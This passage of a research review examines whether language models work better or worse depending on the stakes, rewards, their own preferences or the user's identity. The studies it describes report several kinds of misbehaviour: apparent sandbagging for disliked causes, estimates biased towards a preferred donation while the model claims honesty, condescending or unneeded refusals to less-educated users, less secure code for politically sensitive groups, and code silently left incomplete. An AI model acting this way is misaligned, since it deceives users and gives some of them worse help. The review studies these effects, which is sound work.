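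More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes were ties, leaving 3,865 with a winner. Counting each tie as half a win would lower the overall win rate from 51.2 to about 50.6 per cent, which makes the null result look stronger. But ties can also hide small differences that the judges missed, and a win rate that excludes ties shows which side tends to be better but not by how much. The same caution applies to the 76.8 per cent for the exhortation.

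### Whether the rewards were too small or the models already at their best

Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable rise in the win rate as the gap in utility widened, which would be expected if the null result arose because the preferences were too weak. Each additional unit of utility multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14, and the gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23 units. The tenth of pairs with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57.3 per cent, but the rate rose and fell irregularly across the other groups. An effect may still appear only with extreme rewards, but a promise to save 1,000 people did not produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

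The exhortation easily beat the prompt without one, so the models had room to improve, and a ceiling on quality doesn't explain why the rewards had so little effect. When Zhou and Ackerman compared preferred outcomes with the prompt that had no exhortation, the preferred outcomes won only 48.6 per cent of the time. That prompt already promised money to a children's hospital, so this result could mean that one good cause motivates a model about as well as another, but the comparison with no outcome at all makes this less likely.

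Extended reasoning was also off in the main experiment, so the models might not have considered what the reward meant. Zhou and Ackerman turned reasoning on for the essays and still found no advantage for preferred outcomes. They did not test the other three writing tasks with reasoning on. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, models solved 57.7 per cent with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5 per cent with a less preferred one and 57.3 per cent with none.

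These outcomes are stakes cues, but in the experiment a better essay saves lives only if it wins a contest, whereas a better payroll fix prevents the harm directly. A model could have learned to check code that people are about to run without learning to write better essays for a sponsor. The model may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. An exhortation avoids that problem because a model can follow it without accepting any claim about consequences.

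### What the exhortation and the role cue changed

The exhortation combined a statement that the competition was important with a demand to perform well. The payroll user's equivalent would be "tonight's payroll run matters enormously, so you must get this right". The experiment can't show which part caused the improvement, although the weak results for the career sentence suggest that a statement of importance has little effect by itself.

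The request for effort made essays about 17 words longer, grant abstracts 14 words longer and postmortems 66 words longer. Length alone could sway some judges, but Zhou and Ackerman also found other changes when they had another language model compare a sample of the entries on specific features and adjusted for differences in length. According to this automated judge, the request led to deeper arguments in essays, more concrete remedies in postmortems and more fluent translations.

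The role cue is harder to interpret. Zhou and Ackerman found only one clear change that the judges also favoured, which was that the essays used about seven more rare words per thousand. They suggest that many small improvements added up, since 66 per cent of the features tracked across the four tasks moved in the expected direction, compared with 88 per cent for the exhortation. But a model told that it is a world-class essayist might also choose grander words without thinking harder about the argument. Both prompts described a competent writer, so the result doesn't show what adding a role to an ordinary request would do.

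### Why harmful causes may be different

Harmful causes are the exception to the null results for consequences. Entries written for them won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written for no cause, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals. The essays, grant abstracts and postmortems were also 15 to 25 words shorter on average. Zhou and Ackerman say this looks like sandbagging. A consequence of success can evidently change the quality of a document even when the instructions are the same.

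The models may not have been trying to lose the competition. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and a habit of refusing could make a model's answer shorter and more hesitant. The lower third of the models' rankings also contained outcomes they strongly disfavoured, such as a nationwide ban on abortion, which at least five of the seven models put among their three lowest-ranked policies. Yet less preferred outcomes as a group did not lower quality relative to preferred ones. This pattern fits a learned reaction to harmful requests better than a general tendency to work harder for whatever a model ranks higher.

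### Reading questions and agent tasks

In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave five unnamed models from two developers tasks with objective scores (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*). They derived each model's ranking of 72 potential donation recipients by asking it to compare every possible pair. Each model also ranked half of the recipients directly, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92.

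When a user who had won $1,000 asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' recommendations correlated with their earlier rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. Those rankings came from asking the models which entity had "the most positive impact on the world", which is nearly the same question. The result therefore shows that the models' judgements are stable, but not that the models want anything.

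Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user told the model that a correct answer would win $1,000, which she would donate to a named entity. In two models, accuracy rose with the entity's rank in the model's preferences, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. In a third it tended to fall, and the other two showed no significant relationship. A second set of BoolQ questions gave the same pattern. The differences were tiny. In the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Slama and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

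These questions also gave the models almost no way to try harder. The models had to answer with a single word, "True" or "False", and Slama and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum, so a model could not reread the passage in writing or check its answer. The half-point rise in accuracy was therefore a change in quality without much visible change in effort.

One of the control prompts was closer to the payroll message. Instead of mentioning a donation, the user wrote that she needed to get the answer right "to win the money to support my family". Slama and colleagues plot accuracy under this prompt but report no number for it. In the appendix, they report that two models were more accurate with the donation prompts than with either the family prompt or the plain question, while two others were no more accurate with the donation prompts, or slightly less accurate. Because they describe the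 two controls together, it isn't clear whether mentioning the family improved accuracy over the plain question.

Agent tasks leave more room for effort. Slama and colleagues let the models search the web and run code while attempting 53 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 security challenges from Cybench. The more tasks a model solved, the more money would go to either a preferred or a less preferred entity. None of the five models performed significantly differently for its five favourite entities than for its five least favourite.

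The agent experiment could have missed effects much larger than the difference of about half a percentage point on BoolQ. Each model made 2,650 attempts on GAIA and 800 on Cybench, split evenly between favoured and disfavoured entities. If a model succeeded four times in five and its attempts were independent, the experiment would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 4 percentage points on GAIA and 8 on Cybench. The agent results are therefore evidence against a large incentive effect but provide little evidence about a small one.

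### Choosing a task

Models show much clearer preferences when they can choose what to do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and told them to choose one and do it. In one experiment, both options were the same task, but one was twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models, particularly among those that always reason before answering.

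In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions where an honest answer would probably upset the user. On Wang and colleagues' scale, a model would choose such a question only about one time in seven over an otherwise similar question whose honest answer was not unwelcome. The models preferred questions that allowed a very helpful answer and questions written in a distressed tone. The latter preference could resemble a preference for users with more at stake.

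None of this shows that a model works harder on the tasks it chooses. A person who prefers writing metaphors to converting temperatures may still convert every temperature correctly when that is the job. The payroll user offers only one task, so the model cannot choose another. To test whether tedium reduces effort, an experimenter would have to assign both preferred and tedious tasks and measure whether errors or skipped items increased faster on the tedious ones than their difficulty could explain. Wang and colleagues measured which tasks models chose. They counted output tokens as effort only to match the lengths of the tasks, and they stopped each answer after 300 tokens when models chose between samples of professional work.

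### Biasing an estimate

A model's preference for one outcome can also change its answer without improving it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate possible but mentioned a bet with a friend. They would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Other prompts swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet would favor the good cause half the time.

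Most models' estimates fell more often in the range that would benefit the good cause. This happened about 90 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 58 per cent of the time for GPT-5.6. In one example, where an estimate below 40 million would benefit a good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then revised its figure to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Its summarised reasoning contained statements throughout that it was giving an honest estimate.

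Those revisions used more tokens, and Betley and colleagues found that models tended to reason longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side of the bet. The consequence therefore increased effort, measured in tokens, but not care, because the extra reasoning moved the answer towards a donation instead of towards the number of spots. Swapping the causes moved the estimates in the opposite direction, and both shifts can't have improved accuracy because the number of spots doesn't depend on the bet.

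It is also unclear whose preference the model was serving, because the user practically says which result she wants when she calls one cause good. Betley and colleagues tried a version in which the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. The bias was at or near its strongest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked. Some of the bias in the original version may therefore come from trying to please or protect the user rather than from the model's own view of charity.

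### Persistence when a tool keeps failing

A smaller experiment in *Value Leakage* measured effort more directly. Betley and colleagues told three models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted each model's attempts. They separately asked the models how much they would like a donation to each recipient. The average number of attempts correlated with stated liking at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Gemini could choose the recipient, it was still trying at the 300-turn limit in 68 per cent of runs.

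This experiment is the best evidence here that models put more effort into outcomes they like, but Betley and colleagues call it exploratory. The recipients also differed in ways other than how much the models liked them, since they included charities, a coffee fund and political organisations. GPT-5.5 refused to send money to the Democratic National Committee in all 50 runs. Betley and colleagues excluded refusals, but a model reluctant to fund a political party may give up after one failed attempt instead of refusing, which would look like low effort. The recipient was also part of the user's request, whereas the sponsor in Zhou and Ackerman's study had nothing to do with the essay.

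Making more attempts does not necessarily produce better work. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 tried three times to send money to The Humane League, an animal charity, then reported that no funds had left the wallet and asked how to proceed. Many users would rather the model stop and ask than make a hundred more failed attempts.

Persistence may respond to preferences because a model must choose after each failure whether to continue, and models' preferences show most clearly in their choices. A model writing an essay in one pass has no comparable point at which it decides how good to make it. If this is right, incentives should matter more in long agent tasks, where a model repeatedly decides whether to run another test, than in short answers. The agent experiments by Slama and colleagues didn't detect such an effect, but they could have missed a modest one.

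### Suppressed incentives or shallow associations

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for why stable preferences have so little effect on performance. The first is that training for helpfulness, through RLHF or DPO, creates such strong pressure to perform well that preferences hardly matter. The second is that the preferences are learned associations. A model may rank one charity above another because its training text praises that charity more, without having any goal related to the ranking.

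Exhorting models to try harder works, which rules out the simplest version of the first explanation, that helpfulness training already makes models do their best for everyone. A weaker version is still possible, in which training taught models to set their effort by the user's instructions and ignore other reasons to try harder. This would explain why exhortations work and rewards don't, and why preferences reappear when the user leaves a decision to the model, such as which question to answer or when to stop retrying.

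The association explanation accounts for much of the same evidence with fewer assumptions. An association with a charity would affect advice about that charity, but there is no reason for it to improve a translation. It could also slightly change one-word answers on BoolQ, in different directions for different models, as Slama and colleagues found. It explains the bitcoin transfers less well, unless models gave up sooner on some recipients out of caution. Neither explanation specifically predicts the drop in quality for harmful causes, though training against harmful requests could produce it under both. On present evidence, shallow associations seem the better default explanation for the writing tasks, but the persistence result is a reason not to extend that explanation to agents yet.

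If helpfulness training suppresses the effect of incentives, it makes effort depend less on consequences, whereas the argument about annotators predicts that effort will depend more on them. If the model's preferences were only ever associations, their failure to motivate it is little evidence for or against that argument, because a model could learn from annotators' choices to take more care for the payroll user without preferring any outcome.

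Slama and colleagues suggest testing models with different amounts of helpfulness training. Comparing the same model at different stages could help decide between the two explanations. If helpfulness training suppresses the effect of incentives, the model should respond more to a preferred reward when it has had less of that training, provided that it can already do the task and understand the offer. If its preferences are shallow associations, the reward should make little difference at either stage.

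## Whether the quality of an answer depends on who is asking

A message can reveal more than the stakes of a task. The payroll user might mention that she left school at fifteen, write like someone who learned English late, or say that the program belongs to a political group. If the model gave her a worse fix for any of these reasons, that would be unwarranted context sensitivity.

### How preference training could teach it

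Annotators probably want an answer to suit the person who asked. Suppose a nine-year-old asks why summer is hotter than winter. A good simple answer is that the Earth leans, so in summer the sun shines more directly on our half. But an annotator can choose only between the answers the developer sampled. One might be a correct paragraph about axial tilt, and the other a clear but false sentence saying that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer. The annotator may choose the second for the child, especially if she believes it herself, though she would choose the first for a physics student.

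Here the preferred answer reverses depending on the user, whereas higher stakes may only make care more valuable. Strong optimisation enlarges reversals, so preference training might more easily make accuracy depend on who is asking than on how much is at stake. The reward model also has more evidence about the user than about the stakes, because a writer's vocabulary and spelling appear throughout the prompt, while the stakes may be indicated in a single sentence.

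The same pattern could arise even if annotators don't adjust their standards to suit the person asking. On LMArena, people vote on answers to their own prompts. Someone who knows little about a subject tends to ask about it in plain words and is less likely to notice a plausible error. A reward model trained on those votes could learn to score confident misconceptions highly when the question is plainly worded.

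### Lower accuracy for less educated users

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) described the user as either "very educated" or "very uneducated" before asking questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, reports that accuracy was lower for the "uneducated" users and attributes the gap to imitation of similar exchanges in the training text. Perez and colleagues called the behaviour sandbagging, but lower accuracy alone doesn't show that a model deliberately held back a better answer.

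Their wider study compared models with different amounts of RLHF, a comparison that could show whether preference training was responsible. But two later papers that describe the education experiment report only that accuracy differed between the two kinds of user, not whether the gap grew with more RLHF. One of them, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), also notes that the experiment had no baseline without a user description. Without one, it isn't clear whether the "uneducated" users got worse answers than usual or the "educated" users got better ones.

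In the other paper, Vaugrante and colleagues tried the same idea on the six models and 750 reasoning questions they had used to test EmotionPrompt. Accuracy was about 1 per cent lower with either description than with none, and the models were very slightly more accurate for "uneducated" users than for "educated" ones. With about 4,500 answers per condition, an average gap of 2 or 3 percentage points would probably have been detectable. However, these questions only test reasoning, and a model could do arithmetic correctly for a user who seems uneducated while still repeating popular myths to her.

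Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, along with SciQ, a set of school science questions. Before each multiple-choice question, they placed a short biography of the user, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old. On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly lower when the biography described a less educated user than when there was no biography. On SciQ, Claude showed the clearest drop.

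Many of those biographies differed in several ways at once. The less educated American writes "I didn't get much schoolin'" and talks about fishing and whittling, while the educated one is a Harvard neuroscientist who plays the violin. In a more controlled experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave each pair of users the same hobbies and very similar wording, so the main difference was education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

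| Model and test | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
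| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude shows the pattern most clearly. Its SciQ score was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the more educated one, and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the more educated one. GPT-4 shows no significant differences in this experiment, but its SciQ score fell by 2 to 3 points for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China when another set of biographies was used.

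Llama's results are hard to attribute to education. On SciQ it answered 67 per cent of questions correctly for the more educated American, which was worse than for the less educated one. On the same questions, with biographies based on those of real American doctoral students, it scored 89 to 91 per cent, slightly above its score with no biography. The details of a biography evidently matter a great deal, and in a study with only a few biographies their effects can be mistaken for those of education.

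*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) reports a case in the opposite direction. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small medical model, predicted drug side effects more accurately for users with less education than for those with postgraduate degrees.

### Refusals

Some of the lost accuracy comes from refusals, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted as not correct. Claude refused 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. It refused less educated Americans and well-educated foreigners little or no more often than usual. Averaged over both tests, Claude's accuracy for less educated Iranian and Chinese users fell by about 11 points, so the extra refusals could account for up to roughly two-thirds of the loss.

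Many of the refusals were not about safety. Claude declined to tell a man from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with fishing, folk music or old cars. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44 per cent of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1 per cent for highly educated users.

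Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, found similar refusals for users who were not disadvantaged. They put a one-line description of the user before factual questions from five datasets and asked the model in the system prompt to be objective. Some descriptions fitted the question, and others came at random from a large collection. In one example, a user described as a professional swimmer from Colombia asked which boat builder invented the hovercraft. The model replied that the question did not seem related to the user's background and that it had no relevant knowledge. Without the description, it correctly named Christopher Cockerell.

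Akpinar and colleagues analysed 2,000 cases in which adding a random description of the user had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model responded that it lacked information that it could give without the description. In 565, it mentioned a mismatch between the person and the question, and in 206 it refused for that reason. Such a model is treating every personal detail as relevant to the request, rather than deliberately giving some users worse answers. As a result, people get worse answers when they ask about something outside their apparent interests.

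This problem was much smaller in newer models. With a random description, Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) fell from 87.6 to 60.0 per cent on trivia questions and from 40.2 to 18.1 per cent on biomedical ones. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick (both 2025) lost 3 to 4 points on the biomedical questions and almost nothing on trivia.

Stating an identity can also have a different effect from sounding like a member of a group. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to write one-sentence continuations of passages about race, gender, religion and politics. Telling the models "I'm Black" made refusals more common, while writing the request in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English nearly eliminated them. Answers to the dialect prompts were somewhat closer to the original Wikipedia text, though more negative in tone.

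However, the dialect prompts differed from the plain one in more than dialect. Both said that the user needed help, and the AAVE version asked for something "quick". Similarity to Wikipedia is also a weak measure of quality when a sentence could reasonably end in many ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated identities, and as its title indicates, the conclusion depends on which cue the experimenter picks.

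### Adapting an answer to its reader

It is legitimate to simplify an answer for the reader as long as it is still right. Akpinar and colleagues tested this by describing users whose reading levels ranged from a young student to a specialist researcher. On trivia questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more basic language and more examples for the least advanced readers, and was about as accurate for them (92.5 per cent) as for the most advanced (92.6 per cent).

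The same model answered 53.8 per cent of GPQA's graduate-level science questions correctly for the most advanced readers and 48.5 per cent for the least advanced. The questions are multiple-choice, so the right option is the same for a child and a professor, and the need for a simpler explanation could not justify choosing a different one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, showed no such gap. Akpinar and colleagues report that the Sonnet models often gave less advanced readers wrong answers or steered them towards easier material.

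Expert users did not consistently get better answers either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly less accurate for senior experts than for high school students on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (27.7 against 30.3 per cent). Its score fell much more, from 31.5 per cent to 16.0, when the user was described as sceptical, and to 14.5 when the user was described as credulous. The similar drops for opposite attitudes suggest that the model was reacting more to the mention of checking sources or accepting claims than to how easily the user could be fooled.

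Adaptation is harder to separate from bias in open-ended requests. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave different answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions in some applications. The applications included medical advice, where a user's sex can change the right answer, and politically contested facts, where it should not. A count of changed answers includes both appropriate and inappropriate changes, so it doesn't measure how often users got worse answers.

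### How well the prompt is written

Most users do not introduce themselves, but their writing still reveals something about them. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected real writing requests that people had made to chatbots in Chinese, and had a language model translate each into English at different levels of proficiency. They varied the levels separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capital letters), which "poor English" usually combines. In one request, the user needs an email about Chinese food for a foreign friend's class. The weakest version drops articles and verb endings but still asks for a recommended dish and about 120 words.

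Thirty-four open-weight models, some from 2026, answered 5,000 of these prompts. The models did not copy surface errors such as misspellings, even when a prompt was full of them. In a separate test of three models, however, prompts with thinner content, looser organisation or a narrower vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses. Plain vocabulary might suit a user who wants a simple explanation, but a badly organised letter is little use to someone who asked for help because she cannot write a good one herself.

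Another language model then rated the replies from 1 to 5. It saw a clean translation of the original request instead of the flawed prompt, so the prompt's poor wording could not directly influence its rating. Each one-level improvement in the prompt's content, vocabulary, grammar or mechanics, all measured on four-level scales, was associated with a rating 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. If these effects add up, going from the lowest level to the highest on all four would raise the rating by about one point, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

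Part of this effect arises because vaguer requests are harder to answer, which is not context sensitivity as defined here. At the lowest content level, Zhou and colleagues instructed the translator to make the ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient", but the judge still scored the model's reply against everything the user had originally asked for. People who checked 100 translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so some information was lost.

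Mechanics is a fairer test, because a misspelled request is usually still clear. It had one of the larger effects, which remained when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings. But better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies in that comparison. The judge's ratings correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.55), so small differences between these qualities aren't very reliable. The evidence is stronger for the overall finding that, on everyday writing tasks, recent open models do somewhat worse work for people who write English less well.

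### Code for politically sensitive groups

A prompt can also reveal who will use the work. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks. The system prompt told the model that it was writing code, and most versions added whom the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, and a language model rated how vulnerable the code was. That model agreed with a human about which code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of 85 cases.

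R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time with no added description, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent relative to the baseline, which is about 8 percentage points in absolute terms. R1 wrote only 250 programs for each version of the prompt, and with 120 descriptions to compare, chance alone could produce one or two increases this large. CrowdStrike's most striking example is therefore weaker evidence than its broader finding that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, significantly lowered the security of the code.

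The Tibetan example is also the opposite of what sensitivity to stakes would predict, since faults in an industrial control system can do serious harm. CrowdStrike's other descriptions included "a critical infrastructure system" and "a highly sensitive environment", which signal little besides high stakes. CrowdStrike does not report separate rates for these descriptions, but comparing them with the baseline would directly test whether a model programs more carefully when more depends on the result.

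R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always fulfilled. Before refusing, it sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, often with pieces of code, so it was able to do the task.

Reasoning can reveal other influences that do not appear in the answer. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) compares the two in programming tasks where the prompt described the user. References to nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in the final response than in the reasoning, while greetings were 46.2 points more common. Mentioning someone's nationality in the reasoning shows that the model had registered a detail that a reader of the final answer would often miss, although the mention does not make the code worse.

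### Whether preference training is the cause

None of these experiments shows that preference training causes the gap between users, because none reports that gap for the same model before and after the training. The papers' explanations are mostly conjecture. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that evaluators with little expertise reward answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. That alone would lower accuracy for everyone. A gap would arise only if the evaluators' mistakes were also linked to something in the prompt, as they might be when people judge answers to their own questions.

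They also suggest that RLHF discourages models from answering when an answer might mislead the user. In some of its refusals, Claude said it would not want to guess and mislead someone unfamiliar with the subject, which fits this idea. But GPT-4 was also trained with RLHF and refused almost nobody. If RLHF caused Claude's refusals, the cause must be the particular answers that Anthropic's training rewarded, not the method itself.

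Haq and Saldías summarise two studies that relate more directly to training. In one, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models expressed more positive views of African Americans when a text named their race than when only the dialect implied it, and that this difference was largest in models trained with human feedback. Human feedback may therefore have taught those models to be careful about explicit mentions of race without changing their reaction to dialect. However, these were different models, and the study measured the judgements they expressed about speakers, not the quality of the help they gave them.

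Mire and colleagues found that reward models often scored texts in African American Language lower and were about 4 per cent less accurate on them on average. This is direct evidence of bias in one component of preference training. The most obvious effect of that bias would be to push a model's own writing towards standard English for all users. The payroll fix would be worse for a user who writes in the dialect only if the reward model also valued correct code less after her prompt, which this finding does not show.

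CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain R1's behaviour, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to comply with Chinese rules on political content taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, and that this association spread to unrelated tasks. Such training could have used preference data or, just as easily, examples for the model to imitate.

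CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of R1, an existing Llama model trained on the full R1's responses, and found that its biases were often even stronger. If the smaller model acquired them from those responses, imitation was enough to produce them, and nobody had to prefer worse code for Tibet at that stage of its training.

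## Other causes of the same pattern

Pretraining is also a form of imitation, on a far larger scale than the training of the smaller R1, so a model may already do better work for some prompts than others before preference training. Later training, the way researchers measure effort, cues that the model is being tested, or changes to a commercial service could also produce a similar difference.

### Imitation from pretraining

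People often write more carefully when something important depends on it. A message about a failing payroll run might appear in a company's bug tracker, where a colleague replies with a tested fix, while an idle question about payroll bugs is more likely to appear in a casual chat. A base model predicts what comes next, so it may continue the first message more carefully. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the trade publication CIO Dive a similar explanation of why it can help to tell a model to act as an expert. The web contains physics written by professors and physics questions written by schoolchildren, and the prompt indicates which the model should match.

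Some early evidence comes from Codex, a model that OpenAI made in 2021 by training GPT to predict public code, without preference training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs. The gap remained when the prompt included instructions to write correct code, and it grew with model size. Imitation would explain both the gap and its growth. A model that predicts text well should detect signs of a careless programmer and continue in the same style, and a larger model should detect subtler signs.

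Buggy code can also lower the quality of a model's completions without the model imitating carelessness. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models from the CodeGen and InCoder families, which also learned by predicting code. On one benchmark, they successfully completed programs 41 to 55 per cent of the time when given a correct opening, 3.9 to 9.3 per cent when given no opening, and 0.5 to 3.1 per cent when the opening contained a potential bug. In about 90 per cent of the failures with buggy openings, however, the models' usual completions were the same as for the correct opening, and they failed because they did not compensate for the bug.

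A bug of this kind changes the task, so it is not a context cue. To test imitation, an experimenter could put the bugs in a separate function that the new code never uses, or keep the code the same and change only the surrounding conversation.

Preference-trained models can copy human behaviour described in their prompts. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 a description of people preferring one of two equally valuable currencies. Both models then favoured that currency, though less strongly when choosing it cost more. Their choices also became more loss-averse when the prompt included research reporting strong loss aversion, even though the research described it as a bias. The experiments measured choices rather than effort. Both models had already gone through preference training, so the results do not show that the tendency comes from pretraining.

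If imitation is the cause, the base model should already do better work for the payroll user. Preference training that ignored the stakes would then leave the gap unchanged in log-odds, as shown earlier. A base model continues text instead of answering it, so to test it, an experimenter would have to present the request as part of a document, such as a forum thread that stops where the reply would begin, and change only the sentence about the stakes.

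Imitation could even produce the opposite effect. On a busy forum, "URGENT, my job depends on this" may attract a hasty reply or a complaint about the user's manners, and a base model might reproduce either. An annotator who sympathised with the user would have no reason to prefer the hasty reply. If a plea made the base model's work worse but improved the same model's work after preference training, imitation alone could not explain the change.

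### Shortcuts learned after preference training

Reinforcement learning on checked answers often follows preference training, and developers have a reason to penalise long answers because every token costs money. A model trained this way may learn to skip work that rarely affects its reward.

One small experiment trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight reasoning model, on about 2,400 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a correct one earned

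R = 1 − α·s(z)

where z is how many standard deviations longer the attempt was than the average correct attempt at the same problem, s is a function that turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.4, a correct answer earns 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter than average and 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer. Suppose that checking the answer accounts for this difference in length. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time without checking would have to be right about 95 per cent of the time with it before the check was worth its cost in reward.

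The penalty greatly shortened the model's reasoning, and its accuracy on a recent mathematics contest held up, but it took shortcuts elsewhere. When asked to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens with one error in it, the original model was right in 94 of 100 runs, usually by going through the text word by word. The penalised model was right in 84. In half of its failures, it had checked the text a paragraph at a time and found nothing wrong. Prompting it to work step by step restored the word-by-word method. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 10 points, but the original model had not had any reinforcement learning, so the mathematics training itself may have caused some of the decline.

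A more heavily penalised version also returned incomplete code. Its task was to move one function out of a class (a group of related functions) and return the whole file. On two of the programs, it often made the change correctly but stopped before copying the rest of the class. When the experimenters reordered the code so that a later function also needed editing, the model performed as well as before. It had left out only text it would have copied unchanged, and its reasoning did not mention the omission. A user who replaced her payroll program with the returned file would lose the missing functions.

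The side effects had limits. An evaluation by another language model showed no clear difference between the penalised model's answers to 100 real user requests and those from a version trained the same way without the penalty. The evaluation covered invented facts, confusion, tone and whether the answer contained a suitable amount of information. All the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

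The reward in this experiment did not depend on stakes, but a gap could still arise because the training problems all looked alike. A model that learned to be brief with prompts resembling exam questions might answer a chatty message about somebody's job at greater length just because it looks different. Models also use more tokens on problems that seem harder, and mentioning an imminent payroll run might make the bug seem harder to find.

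In that case, other chatty sentences should work nearly as well. For example, "I'm writing this from the kitchen table" would make the payroll message look less like an exam question without raising the stakes. If annotators' preferences were the cause, this sentence should have little effect. The two explanations also imply different timing, since a gap caused by length penalties should first appear after the reinforcement learning stage that applied them.

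### Longer answers and altered wording

Some apparent differences in quality come from the measurement, such as those caused by judges' preference for longer answers. Length-controlled comparison tries to remove this bias by estimating how often an answer would win if its rival were equally long. A simple version fits the formula

log-odds of winning = a + b·d

to many pairs of answers, where d is how much longer the answer with the stakes cue is. The value of b shows how much judges reward length, and a is what remains when the lengths are equal. Suppose that b is 0.4 for every 100 extra words and that the answer with the stakes cue wins 62 per cent of the time when it is 100 words longer. At equal length, the formula predicts that it would win only 52 per cent of the time.

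Adjusting for length can also remove real differences in care, because some checks take words to report. Testing with planted faults avoids this problem. If the stakes cue only makes answers longer, the model should find the midnight bug equally often with and without the cue. A model that learned from annotators to take more care when stakes are high should find the bug more often when the cue is present.

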